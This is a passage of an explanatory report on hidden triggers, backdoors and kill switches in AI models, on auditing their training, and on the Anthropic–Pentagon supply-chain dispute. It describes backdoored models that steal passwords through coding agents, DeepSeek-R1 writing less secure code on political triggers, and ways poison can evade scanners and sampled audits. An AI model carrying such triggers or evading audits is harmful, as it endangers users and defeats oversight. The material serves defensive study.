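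As with AI code review, attackers can test a backdoor against the same scanners first, so a clean scan is weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker knew which scanner the buyer would use.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

Researchers planted all the backdoors in weights described above to study them. No one appears to have shown publicly that a major developer released a model with a secret trigger in its weights. The best-known suspicious case is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

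In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that certain political words in a prompt made DeepSeek's model write less secure code. Without such words, 19% of the code it wrote was vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike ran the model from the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused the difference.

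The model also refused about 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. It often planned a full answer in its visible reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch".

CrowdStrike suggested that the effect might be an accident of training the model to follow Chinese content rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had deliberately trained it to write insecure code. A model that learns to treat certain words as undesirable may respond worse to them in unrelated tasks. Other researchers have found such side effects. In one case, training a model to write insecure code also made it hostile in ordinary conversation. Alternatively, the model may associate some places or groups with a different kind of software, or it may simply do worse when a prompt contains irrelevant details.

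The size of the effect fits these explanations better than a planted trigger. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor worked every time, while mentioning Tibet raised an already high failure rate by about eight percentage points. But a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect because it is easy to deny, so the figures do not settle the question. The training data might help, but DeepSeek has not published it.

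Banerjee, writing for an AI policy team, distinguishes systematic political bias from basic backdoors and from "secret loyalties", in which a model covertly serves someone's interests across many situations. On the public evidence, DeepSeek-R1 looks most like bias. Insecure code would be just as dangerous to a hospital in Lhasa whichever of these caused it.

### When a trigger amounts to a kill switch

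A trigger is a kill switch only if it disables the system. A single refusal is not enough, because the assistant can still answer the next question. The following examples apply this to the hospital:

| Hidden behaviour | Is it a kill switch? |
|---|---|
| The model refuses every question after the contract ends | Yes, because a preset date disables it |
| The model produces gibberish whenever a document contains a secret phrase | Yes, if an outsider can get the phrase into enough documents to make the assistant unusable |
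| The model gives slightly worse advice after a certain date | No, but it is a hidden control path |
| The model refuses to discuss one political movement | No, because everything else still works |

The effect of the second example depends on the rest of the platform. The model receives only the passages related to each question, so a phrase in one patient's letter would affect only questions for which that letter was retrieved. The same phrase in a guideline that the assistant used all day could stop most of the service.

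Slightly worse advice could do more harm than a complete stop, because doctors might follow it for months. If the assistant stopped answering, they would notice within minutes and go back to working without it.

### What an agent's permissions do to the harm

A hidden trigger can do much more damage in an agent than in a model that only writes text, because the agent can act without a person. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, describe six levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting the next line to starting tasks unprompted. They consider the moves to levels 3 and 4 especially important for security. At level 3, the agent starts running commands, so a bad output can affect the developer's machine. At level 4, people review only the finished work, and by then the harm may have reached shared systems.

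ProjectDiscovery's backdoor depended on this kind of access. The model could steal a password only by requesting a command, which the coding agent then ran. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned training data or a poisoned copy of a model can let an attacker run programs through a coding agent.

The hospital's assistant could have similar permissions. If it can only draft answers, a trigger can make it give a doctor bad advice. If it can also change prescriptions, cancel appointments or delete records, a trigger can make it do those things too, possibly for many patients before anyone notices.

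Ordinary source code normally sets these limits, and here code review is useful again. A reviewer can check which tools the agent may call, which of them need a person's approval, and whether the model has any way around that step. For example, the program might contain this rule:

```
if action changes a patient record:
    wait for a doctor's approval
```

If the rest of the program blocks every change to a record until a doctor approves it, a hidden trigger cannot bypass that check, whatever the weights contain. The doctor still has to read the proposed change before approving it, and the model may have written a convincing reason for it.

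## Fully open models and the path from weights back to data

Debian's rebuilders check a binary by rebuilding it from source. For a language model, the training data and code are the equivalent of the source, and the training run is the equivalent of the build. If the hospital could repeat the run and get the same weights, it would know which documents its model had learned from. Few developers publish enough for anyone to try, and even when they do, a repeat run can seldom match the weights exactly.

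### What fully open models publish

Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, makes the Olmo models. It announced the current main family, Olmo 3, in November 2025 and added improved versions with 32 billion weights that December (Ai2, *Olmo 3*, 2025). In the technical report, also titled *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) promise "every stage, checkpoint, data point, and dependency". A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

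Apertus was developed by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and has versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first release. In September 2026, the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a much smaller model built specifically so that outsiders could check its training.

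| | Olmo 3 | Apertus 1.0 | Open-1B | Typical open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text itself | Scripts that rebuild it | The text itself | At most a description |
| Order of the data | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Fixed by a published number | No |
| Training code | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a proprietary library | Usually not |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Yes | Yes | One every 100 steps | Usually not |
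| Training logs | Yes | Not listed | A hash for every step | No |

To repeat a training run, an auditor also needs the order in which the model was trained on the data. For Olmo 3 and Apertus, the auditor has to work out this order from the code and settings. *SwaFlow* (2026), which presents an experimental type of language model, publishes the order, along with code to regenerate and check it.

A model can be labelled "fully open" before all its parts are released. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. According to the model's page, swiss-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the technical report, training pipelines and intermediate checkpoints would follow "in the coming weeks". The developers also update their data filters in response to requests to delete personal data. This protects privacy, but an auditor of an older version needs the filters and data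 used for that version.

The hospital's models, Gemma and Mistral Small, are open-weight. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, developers of such models often reveal little about the training data beyond the number of tokens. Switching to a fully open model need not make the answers much worse. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the fully open Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored higher than Gemma 3 27B on all 16 benchmarks. However, Olmo writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Gemma 3 is one generation older than the hospital's Gemma.

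### The definition of open source AI

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves open-source licences, published a definition of open source AI in October 2024. As Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, a developer has to release three things:

- the complete source code for training and running the system
- the weights and other parameters
- enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system

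The developer therefore doesn't have to release the data. The Initiative accepted this because many training datasets contain personal or copyrighted text that no one can legally share. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity, objected that information about the data can't replace the data itself. Some Debian developers argued that most models meeting the definition would fail Debian's own rules for free software.

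The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three levels, and the highest requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Hatta points out that even with all of these, repeating the training may not produce identical weights.

The compromise on data matters a great deal for hidden triggers. Suppose the hospital trained a substantially equivalent model on similar documents. If someone had poisoned the original data, the new model would probably lack the trigger, and its weights would differ from the vendor's. But the weights would also differ if the original data were clean, so the hospital couldn't tell from the difference whether the vendor's model had a trigger.

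### Why a second run gives different weights

Computers store the numbers used in training with a limited number of digits, and they round after almost every calculation. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits:

```
(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4  →  1000 + 0.4  →  1000
1000 + (0.4 + 0.4)  →  1000 + 0.8  →  1001
```

In the first line, the computer rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 twice, losing both small numbers. In the second, it adds the small numbers first, and their sum is large enough to change the result. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6.

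A GPU splits a long sum among many processing units and then combines their results. Some common methods add these results in the order they arrive, which can change between runs. *DASH* (2026) measured differences of about 0.0001 in gradients, the numbers the training program uses to adjust the weights, when a GPU repeated the same calculation. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences can grow. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites findings that two training runs differing only in such effects produce meaningfully different models.

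Random numbers cause further differences. Training uses them to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. Developers normally make them repeatable by choosing a seed, the number from which a generator computes all the others. But an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU and an ordinary processor produce different sequences from the same seed. Changing the number of GPUs also usually changes the order of the data.

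Results can also depend on the software version. Hatta notes that PyTorch's developers do not guarantee identical results across versions or types of hardware. Some programs time several methods for a calculation just before running it and pick the fastest, so even the same software on the same machine can use a different method the next time.

### What exact repetition costs

The same rounding problem affects a finished model. The hospital's assistant may answer the same question differently when the GPU handles more questions at once, because the GPU then adds numbers in a different order. In September 2025 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released code that prevents this, and an 8-billion-weight model gave identical output in 1,000 runs. Hatta puts the loss of speed at about 61.5%, which the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later cut to about 34%. *Deterministic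 Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends exact repetition to setups with different numbers of GPUs.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has done this for training on a large scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training code that always adds numbers in the same order, with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted this mainly to find faults in its own hardware and software. V4 is an open-weight model, so outsiders lack the full data needed to repeat the run. They do have the data for Olmo 3, but they cannot repeat its training run exactly.

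Open-1B's data is published, and its results can be reproduced exactly. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic program gives the same result each time on the same machine, while a reproducible one gives the same result, bit for bit, on different kinds of machine. An outside auditor needs reproducibility because few auditors have the same hardware as the developer.

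Gensyn's library, RepOps, produces the same results on different hardware by fixing every step that could vary between machines. It adds numbers in one fixed order, and it rounds after every multiplication and again after every addition, although some chips can do both with a single rounding. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps does the same on all other hardware. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the sequence doesn't depend on the machine. The seed also determines the order of the data, regardless of the number of GPUs.

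All this made training about five times slower than ordinary PyTorch on the 48 GPUs that Gensyn used. Gensyn trained Open-1B, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as Ai2 used for its comparable OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where the Ai2 model averaged 31.9, so the method hasn't yet produced a model the hospital would want.

Larger models would cost much more to check. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight Think model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. With the same slowdown as Open-1B, a reproducible version would cost roughly $14 million, and so would each full repetition.

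### Auditing Open-1B step by step

An auditor can check one step of Gensyn's training run on a single machine by loading a published checkpoint, replaying the step and comparing the hash of the result with the one Gensyn published. The audit program does the calculations of all 48 GPUs in the original cluster one after another and combines them in the same order as the cluster did. Gensyn doesn't expect anyone to repeat the whole run, which took the cluster about four weeks and would take a single GPU of the same type more than three years. If many people each check different steps, together they can cover all 80,957 steps.

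Because the match has to be exact, a dishonest trainer can change very little without being detected. One extra document would change the weights and therefore the hash. The seed determines the starting weights, so the audit also covers the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer could hide a backdoor in those numbers.

Replaying only some of the training steps gives much weaker assurance. The 250 documents that were enough in the poisoning experiments would fit into a single Open-1B step, which holds about 4.7 million tokens. Auditors who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have a 99% chance of missing that one. Poison packed into a single step might not survive the rest of the training, but a trainer could test that beforehand. Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps outsiders have checked.

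The audit also relies on the RepOps library, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary. If the library altered the weights in the same way on every machine, all the hashes would still match, as they would with Thompson's compiler. An independent program that followed the same arithmetic rules could test for this, much as Wheeler used a second compiler to check the first.

Finally, the audit covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. A hospital would use a model further trained to follow instructions. ProjectDiscovery planted its backdoor during that kind of later training, so even a perfect record of pretraining would not have revealed it.

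### Repeating segments with a margin for error

Most developers don't train in a bitwise-reproducible way, but a verifier can still repeat parts of their runs approximately. The trainer hands over the checkpoints and the data used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the stated data and compares the result with the next:

```
error = distance(recomputed weights, reported weights)
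accept if error < margin
```

The margin has to allow for rounding differences between machines. A dishonest trainer can try to exploit this margin through data forging, introduced in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). The trainer secretly uses one batch of documents, then looks for a harmless batch that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and reports that one instead.

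*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors from such forgeries with those from ordinary hardware differences. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier with a tight error margin would catch them. The researchers suspect that finding a valid batch with exactly the same effect is computationally infeasible, even for simple models, but they have not proved it. A better forgery might therefore still pass. Poisoned data might also go undetected in any training segment that the verifier doesn't repeat.

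### Proofs of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. They define a proof of training data as a procedure a trainer can use to convince a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. The verifier sees the data, code and checkpoints but can keep them confidential, so a closed vendor could use the method much as Huawei used the centre in Banbury.

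Their main test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so they calculate:

```
memorisation = average loss on unseen text - loss on this text
```

In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, memorisation of a segment of training data was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. If a trainer invented checkpoints or left out much of the data it said it had used, these peaks would be missing or too low. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original run.

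The trainer also has to commit to a random seed in advance, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could choose "random" starting weights already close to the finished model and then invent an innocent-looking training history for it.

The 2021 paper on forging describes work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in which the order of harmless training examples was enough to teach a model behaviour that none of the examples contained. If the trainer was free to choose the order, a reviewer could read every document, correctly find nothing wrong and still miss an attack.

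Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that does much less work than the original training is "near certain" to miss a false report that differs from the real data in only a few points, which is the method's main weakness. The method is good at catching a developer who hides a whole category of data, such as a collection of pirated books, but a developer could still leave 250 poisoned documents out of the report.

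### Signed models and records of origin

Signing a model is the easiest check. The developer calculates a hash of the weights and signs it with a secret key, and the hospital verifies the signature with the matching public key. This detects changes made to the file on its way to the hospital, but not a trigger the developer put in the weights before signing them.

A signed record of origin adds a statement of which code, data and machines produced the file. SLSA and in-toto, two systems for such records in ordinary software, can also cover models. A dishonest trainer can sign a false record, and an intruder who controls the training system can get a genuine signature on a poisoned model. The record still helps investigators because it commits the signer to a specific account that other evidence may contradict.

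Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, write that these systems "relocate" the gap from the model to whoever signs for it, rather than closing it. They cite an attack on LiteLLM in early 2026, in which intruders compromised the project's automated build process and published a release that stole passwords and keys. A valid signature offered no protection because the legitimate build system produced the malicious release.

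### Can training become a reproducible build?

Cesarano and Monperrus call the underlying problem the verifiability gap. An outsider should be able to verify that a model is what its developer says it is without trusting the developer. Comparing hashes cannot verify this for a model, because even honestly repeating the training produces a different hash.

They suggest shrinking the part that nobody can check. Preparing the data, converting the weights to another format and compressing them to fit smaller GPUs can all be deterministic, so outsiders can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training would then depend on a signed record or special hardware. If a supplier gave the hospital a compressed version of a public model, the hospital could check it today by compressing the original with the same tools and settings and comparing the hashes.

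Hatta wants to go further and make training reproducible. Hatta starts from copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a program to supply its source code. That requirement protects users only because the source can be turned into the program. A model's published inputs don't produce its weights as reliably, so Hatta argues that reproducibility should take over the role of the licence. Nobody can audit a trillion weights by reading them, but if training is reproducible, outsiders can check that the stated inputs produce the stated model.

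Hatta's requirements for today's models include a complete list of inputs, a deterministic training process, and disclosure of the software and hardware. They also include independent organisations that retrain models and publish hashes, as Debian's rebuilders do for packages. For future systems that improve themselves, Hatta adds a signed log of every change and a rule that each change must keep the system reproducible, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee that reproducibility.

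Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible", whereas Hatta considers exact repetition a solvable engineering problem. Open-1B, which came out after both papers, supports Hatta, at least for a small model. But Cesarano and Monperrus are right about the models a hospital can choose from now, including the fully open ones.

Cost is the harder objection. Hatta accepts that requiring developers to repeat the training of a trillion-weight model exactly makes little sense at 2026 prices, and that strict rules could favour large companies. Hatta therefore proposes starting with small, specialised models and letting outsiders repeat only samples of larger training runs. That would make reproducibility affordable, but sampling is weakest against attacks that need only a few documents.

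### Finding a few hundred documents among billions

If auditors replay every training step of Open-1B and every hash matches, they know that the weights came only from the published documents, in the published order. If some of those documents are poisoned, the hashes still match, just as every rebuild of the XZ package would have contained the backdoor.

Open data helps most once an investigator has something specific to look for. If the hospital's assistant produced gibberish after a certain phrase, an investigator could search the training data for that phrase and see which documents contained it. Ettinger and colleagues say that people can trace Olmo 3's reasoning back to its original training data. If only the weights were open, the hospital could confirm that the phrase caused the problem but could not find out where the model had learned to respond that way.

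Without a clue about where to look, searching the training data is an enormous task. Open-1B's collection has 332 million documents, averaging 1,356 tokens each. One person reading nonstop at four minutes per document would need about 2,500 years to finish. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 billion documents if they are of similar length.

AI can read that much text, but it has to avoid false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one document in a thousand would flag about 332,000 harmless documents in Open-1B's collection and 11 million in one the size of Apertus's. Apertus's developers created artificial documents for research on poisoning and published them separately, so auditors could use them to measure how well a scanner works on Apertus.

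An attacker would try to make the documents look ordinary. Gensyn relied mostly on filters that the makers of its source datasets had already applied. These filters select for quality and remove duplicates. A well-written medical article dated 2028 that recommends slightly too high a dose could pass them all, and a reader would probably think the dose was a mistake.

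## Anthropic, the Pentagon and control over a closed model

Anthropic does not publish the weights or training data of its Claude models, so an outsider who suspects a hidden control has to rely on other evidence. In 2026 two American courts weighed such evidence after the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could shut Claude down during a military operation. Anthropic's executives swore that it could not, and the government stopped pressing that argument. By the summer the two sides were arguing about what Anthropic might train into its next model.

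### Two restrictions and two designations

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for their use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but the terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

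In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military.

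Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The formal designations followed in March under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

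| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

The rulings may differ partly because "any person" is a broader category than "an adversary". In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the 2010 law. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views, and that the company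 had received a fair chance to object.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems despite Anthropic's win in August. Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026) reported that the company asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

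The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

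### From a kill switch to a "poisoned" update

The Pentagon's case began with a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. In the memo, he called Claude a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", but did not explain how Anthropic could gain technical access to a running copy.

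In a sworn declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government later told Lin that it feared an updated model that Anthropic had "poisoned", and that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

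The government cited several events as reasons to distrust Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to another Pentagon supplier. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Michael, Anthropic had also suggested that the Pentagon could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Anthropic replied that it had no objection to the operation, and that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, which the company then helped to adapt.

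Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered the technical allegations under oath. Ramasamy wrote that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'", and gave details about Claude Gov, the version for national security customers:

- Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. After that it cannot see the users' prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model.
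- The model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it.
- A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block an answer.
- The two restrictions exist only in the contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

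Anthropic repeated the main point to the appeals court in April. The company said in its filing that it has no visibility into a deployed model and no technical ability to control it, according to the summary in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

This is better evidence than the denial that Nvidia published on its blog. Lying under oath is a crime, and the government, Ramasamy's opponent in court, offered no evidence against the statement despite having a strong motive to contradict it and access to people who run the machines. However, Ramasamy works for Anthropic, and a court order can call a fact "undisputed" because the other side did not contest it with evidence, even if no independent expert checked it. The tests that Ramasamy described examine the model's answers to realistic prompts, not its weights.

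### How the judges treated the evidence

Lin accepted Ramasamy's account and wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can read. Its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, and Lin found nothing to justify inferring from the company's stubbornness in negotiations that it would commit sabotage. Lin noted that many suppliers of defence software could hide an unwanted function in an update.

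The government's conduct further weakened its case. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Two days after writing the memo, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The appeals court's majority could reach the opposite result without finding that a kill switch existed. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon still worried that "the model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could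 simply not buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Katsas wrote the September opinion. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion and left the balancing of risks to the president and the defence secretary.

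Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, on the question of whether Anthropic fell within the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The courts therefore differ much less about the technology than their results suggest. Neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to interfere with a running copy of Claude. Lin wanted some reason to believe that Anthropic in particular would commit sabotage, while the majority was willing to let the Pentagon act on what the company openly did and might do next. The majority's approach suits a military that can't risk discovering a problem during a war. But it would also let the government ban almost any AI supplier it had fallen out with, since every supplier decides what its model will refuse.

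### What open code or open weights would have settled

The dispute involved three separate powers a vendor might have: switching off a running copy, changing the next version, and training a model to refuse certain tasks. Open code and open weights would have affected each differently.

Someone could check whether Anthropic can switch off a running copy by reading the program that runs Claude on the Pentagon's systems and looking for outside commands or a licence check. But whoever runs the servers can record and block their connections, which is a more direct test of remote access. Source code would be most useful for finding a shut-off that needs no connection, such as a preset stop date, but only if the code matched the binary. Ramasamy's statement covers only Anthropic, and a cloud provider or contractor that runs the model for the Pentagon could presumably still turn it off.

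Source code would reveal very little about the next version, because the main change is a new set of weights. The Pentagon already decides whether to install each new model, so a poisoned one would first have to pass its tests. Open weights would let outside researchers test the model too. Open weights would also make it easier to reject an update, since the Pentagon could keep the old model permanently and pay somebody else to improve it. With a closed model, the customer can keep the old version only as long as the contract allows.

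Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. According to Lawfare, the government worried about guardrails that the company had not disclosed. Open weights would have helped most with this concern, because the Pentagon could have measured the refusals itself and removed them, as the makers of "abliterated" models do.

Even with the weights, the Pentagon could not have ruled out a hidden trigger. A model can contain one even if it never changes after deployment, and tests with realistic prompts would probably miss it. The government was right that a vendor could poison a model without being easily detected. But it had no evidence that Anthropic intended to, and the same worry applies to models from Anthropic's competitors, including open-weight ones.

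The original disagreement was about who should set limits on military AI. Both sides could read the two restrictions in the contract, so inspecting the software would not have helped settle it.

### Suspending access to a hosted model

Ramasamy's assurances apply to copies that Anthropic has handed over. A customer of a hosted model is in a weaker position, because the vendor can suspend the account. The vendor's government can also force the vendor to do so, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

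In the Pentagon dispute, the government itself cut off federal users' access to Anthropic's models. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, announced that its shared AI service would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. Other agencies blocked Claude within days. Anthropic had promised the Pentagon continued access during any transition, for "as long as required", but that promise could not help employees whose own agencies had blocked the service.

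Vendors have also cut off access on their own initiative. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its models from 9 July. OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule, since China had never been on its list of supported countries. But many developers had been getting around the rule, and they had about two weeks to find a replacement. Chinese AI companies quickly offered them discounts and help with switching.

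In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that it had checked its own business records without reading the customer's data. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. A customer that leaves a hosted service can take its data but not a closed model.

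The Microsoft case gives the Pentagon reason to worry about depending on an American technology company, since Microsoft cut off a military customer over surveillance. But it also supports Anthropic's side of the argument over Claude, because it shows that how a customer gets the model matters. Microsoft could disable those services because it ran them, whereas Anthropic swore that it could not reach the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

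Defenders of the power to suspend access argue that it is one of the few ways to stop a customer from using AI for fraud, hacking or repression once the misuse is discovered. Critics reply that the vendor both makes the accusation and rules on it, and that customers who did nothing wrong can lose the service along with the guilty ones, as happened in June 2026.

A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is free of the developer's control, but the developer can no longer stop misuse. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models banned military use, but in 2024 researchers linked to China's army published work on a military intelligence tool based on one of them. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off.

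| What the vendor can do | Hosted model | Closed model on the customer's servers | Open-weight model on the customer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a running copy | Yes | Not if it has no access and the software has no built-in shut-off | Not if the software around the model has no hidden control |
| Change the version in use | Yes, unless the contract prevents it | Only if the customer installs the new one | Only if the customer installs the new one |
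| Train the model to refuse tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the customer can retrain it |

A hospital rarely has the Pentagon's bargaining power, but it can use some of the same kinds of evidence. It can ask the vendor to state in the contract that the product contains no disabling code and that the vendor has no remote access, and to specify how much notice it will give before suspending the service. If one of these statements is false, the hospital can claim damages, though many software contracts cap them at a fraction of what a long outage would cost. A contract also can't stop a government from ordering a suspension.

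The hospital can prepare for that by keeping an open-weight model on its own servers as a reserve. It would have to pay for GPUs that are idle most of the time and for staff who can run them. It would also need to test the reserve regularly with questions its doctors ask, because a model that does well on general benchmarks may do badly with the hospital's own documents.

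## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and checks on software in someone else's data centre

A customer of a hosted AI service cannot look inside the vendor's servers, but the chips in those servers can produce evidence of what software is running. Apple has relied on such evidence since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple designed the service to stop anyone, including its own staff, from reading users' data. The same kind of evidence can help a customer judge whether a hosted service has a hidden control path.

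### Remote attestation and roots of trust

Remote attestation, the signed hardware report that Nvidia uses to check its GPUs' firmware, lets another party check from afar what software a machine has loaded. The process usually begins with a small program built into the chip. Before it starts the next piece of software, it combines that software's hash with a running value, and each later piece does the same for the one after it:

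```
measurement = hash(measurement, next piece of software)
```

A change to any piece changes the final measurement. The chip signs this measurement with a secret key that never leaves the chip, and the chip maker's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A good attestation report also includes a nonce (a fresh random number) from the other party and a public key for encrypting data sent to that machine.

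A root of trust is the key or component that all later checks depend on but cannot verify. If the chip's built-in program recorded a false measurement, or the maker certified a fake chip, every later check would still pass.

Customers therefore need to know who supplies the root of trust. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* separates the tasks of measuring software, storing the measurements and signing the report. On one type of virtual machine that Google rents out, AMD's hardware only encrypts the memory. The machine's firmware and a virtual security chip do all three tasks, and both are part of Google's platform, so a customer who distrusted Google would learn little from the report.

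### One request through Apple's system

Suppose that a doctor asks an iPhone to summarise a long letter, and the phone needs a larger model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens:

1. Apple has already entered the measurements of each software release in a public transparency log.
2. When a server starts, it loads only code that Apple has signed, and its chip signs a report of that code.
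3. The phone asks for available servers, and Apple's system offers a small selection without knowing who is asking.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its measurements with the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.
5. An outside company relays the request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
6. The server decrypts the letter, writes the summary, sends it back and deletes the data.

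If no server passes, the phone sends nothing.

Anyone can detect later changes or deletions in a transparency log because its entries are chained together. In a simple version, each new entry changes a value called the head:

```
head = hash(previous head, new entry)
```

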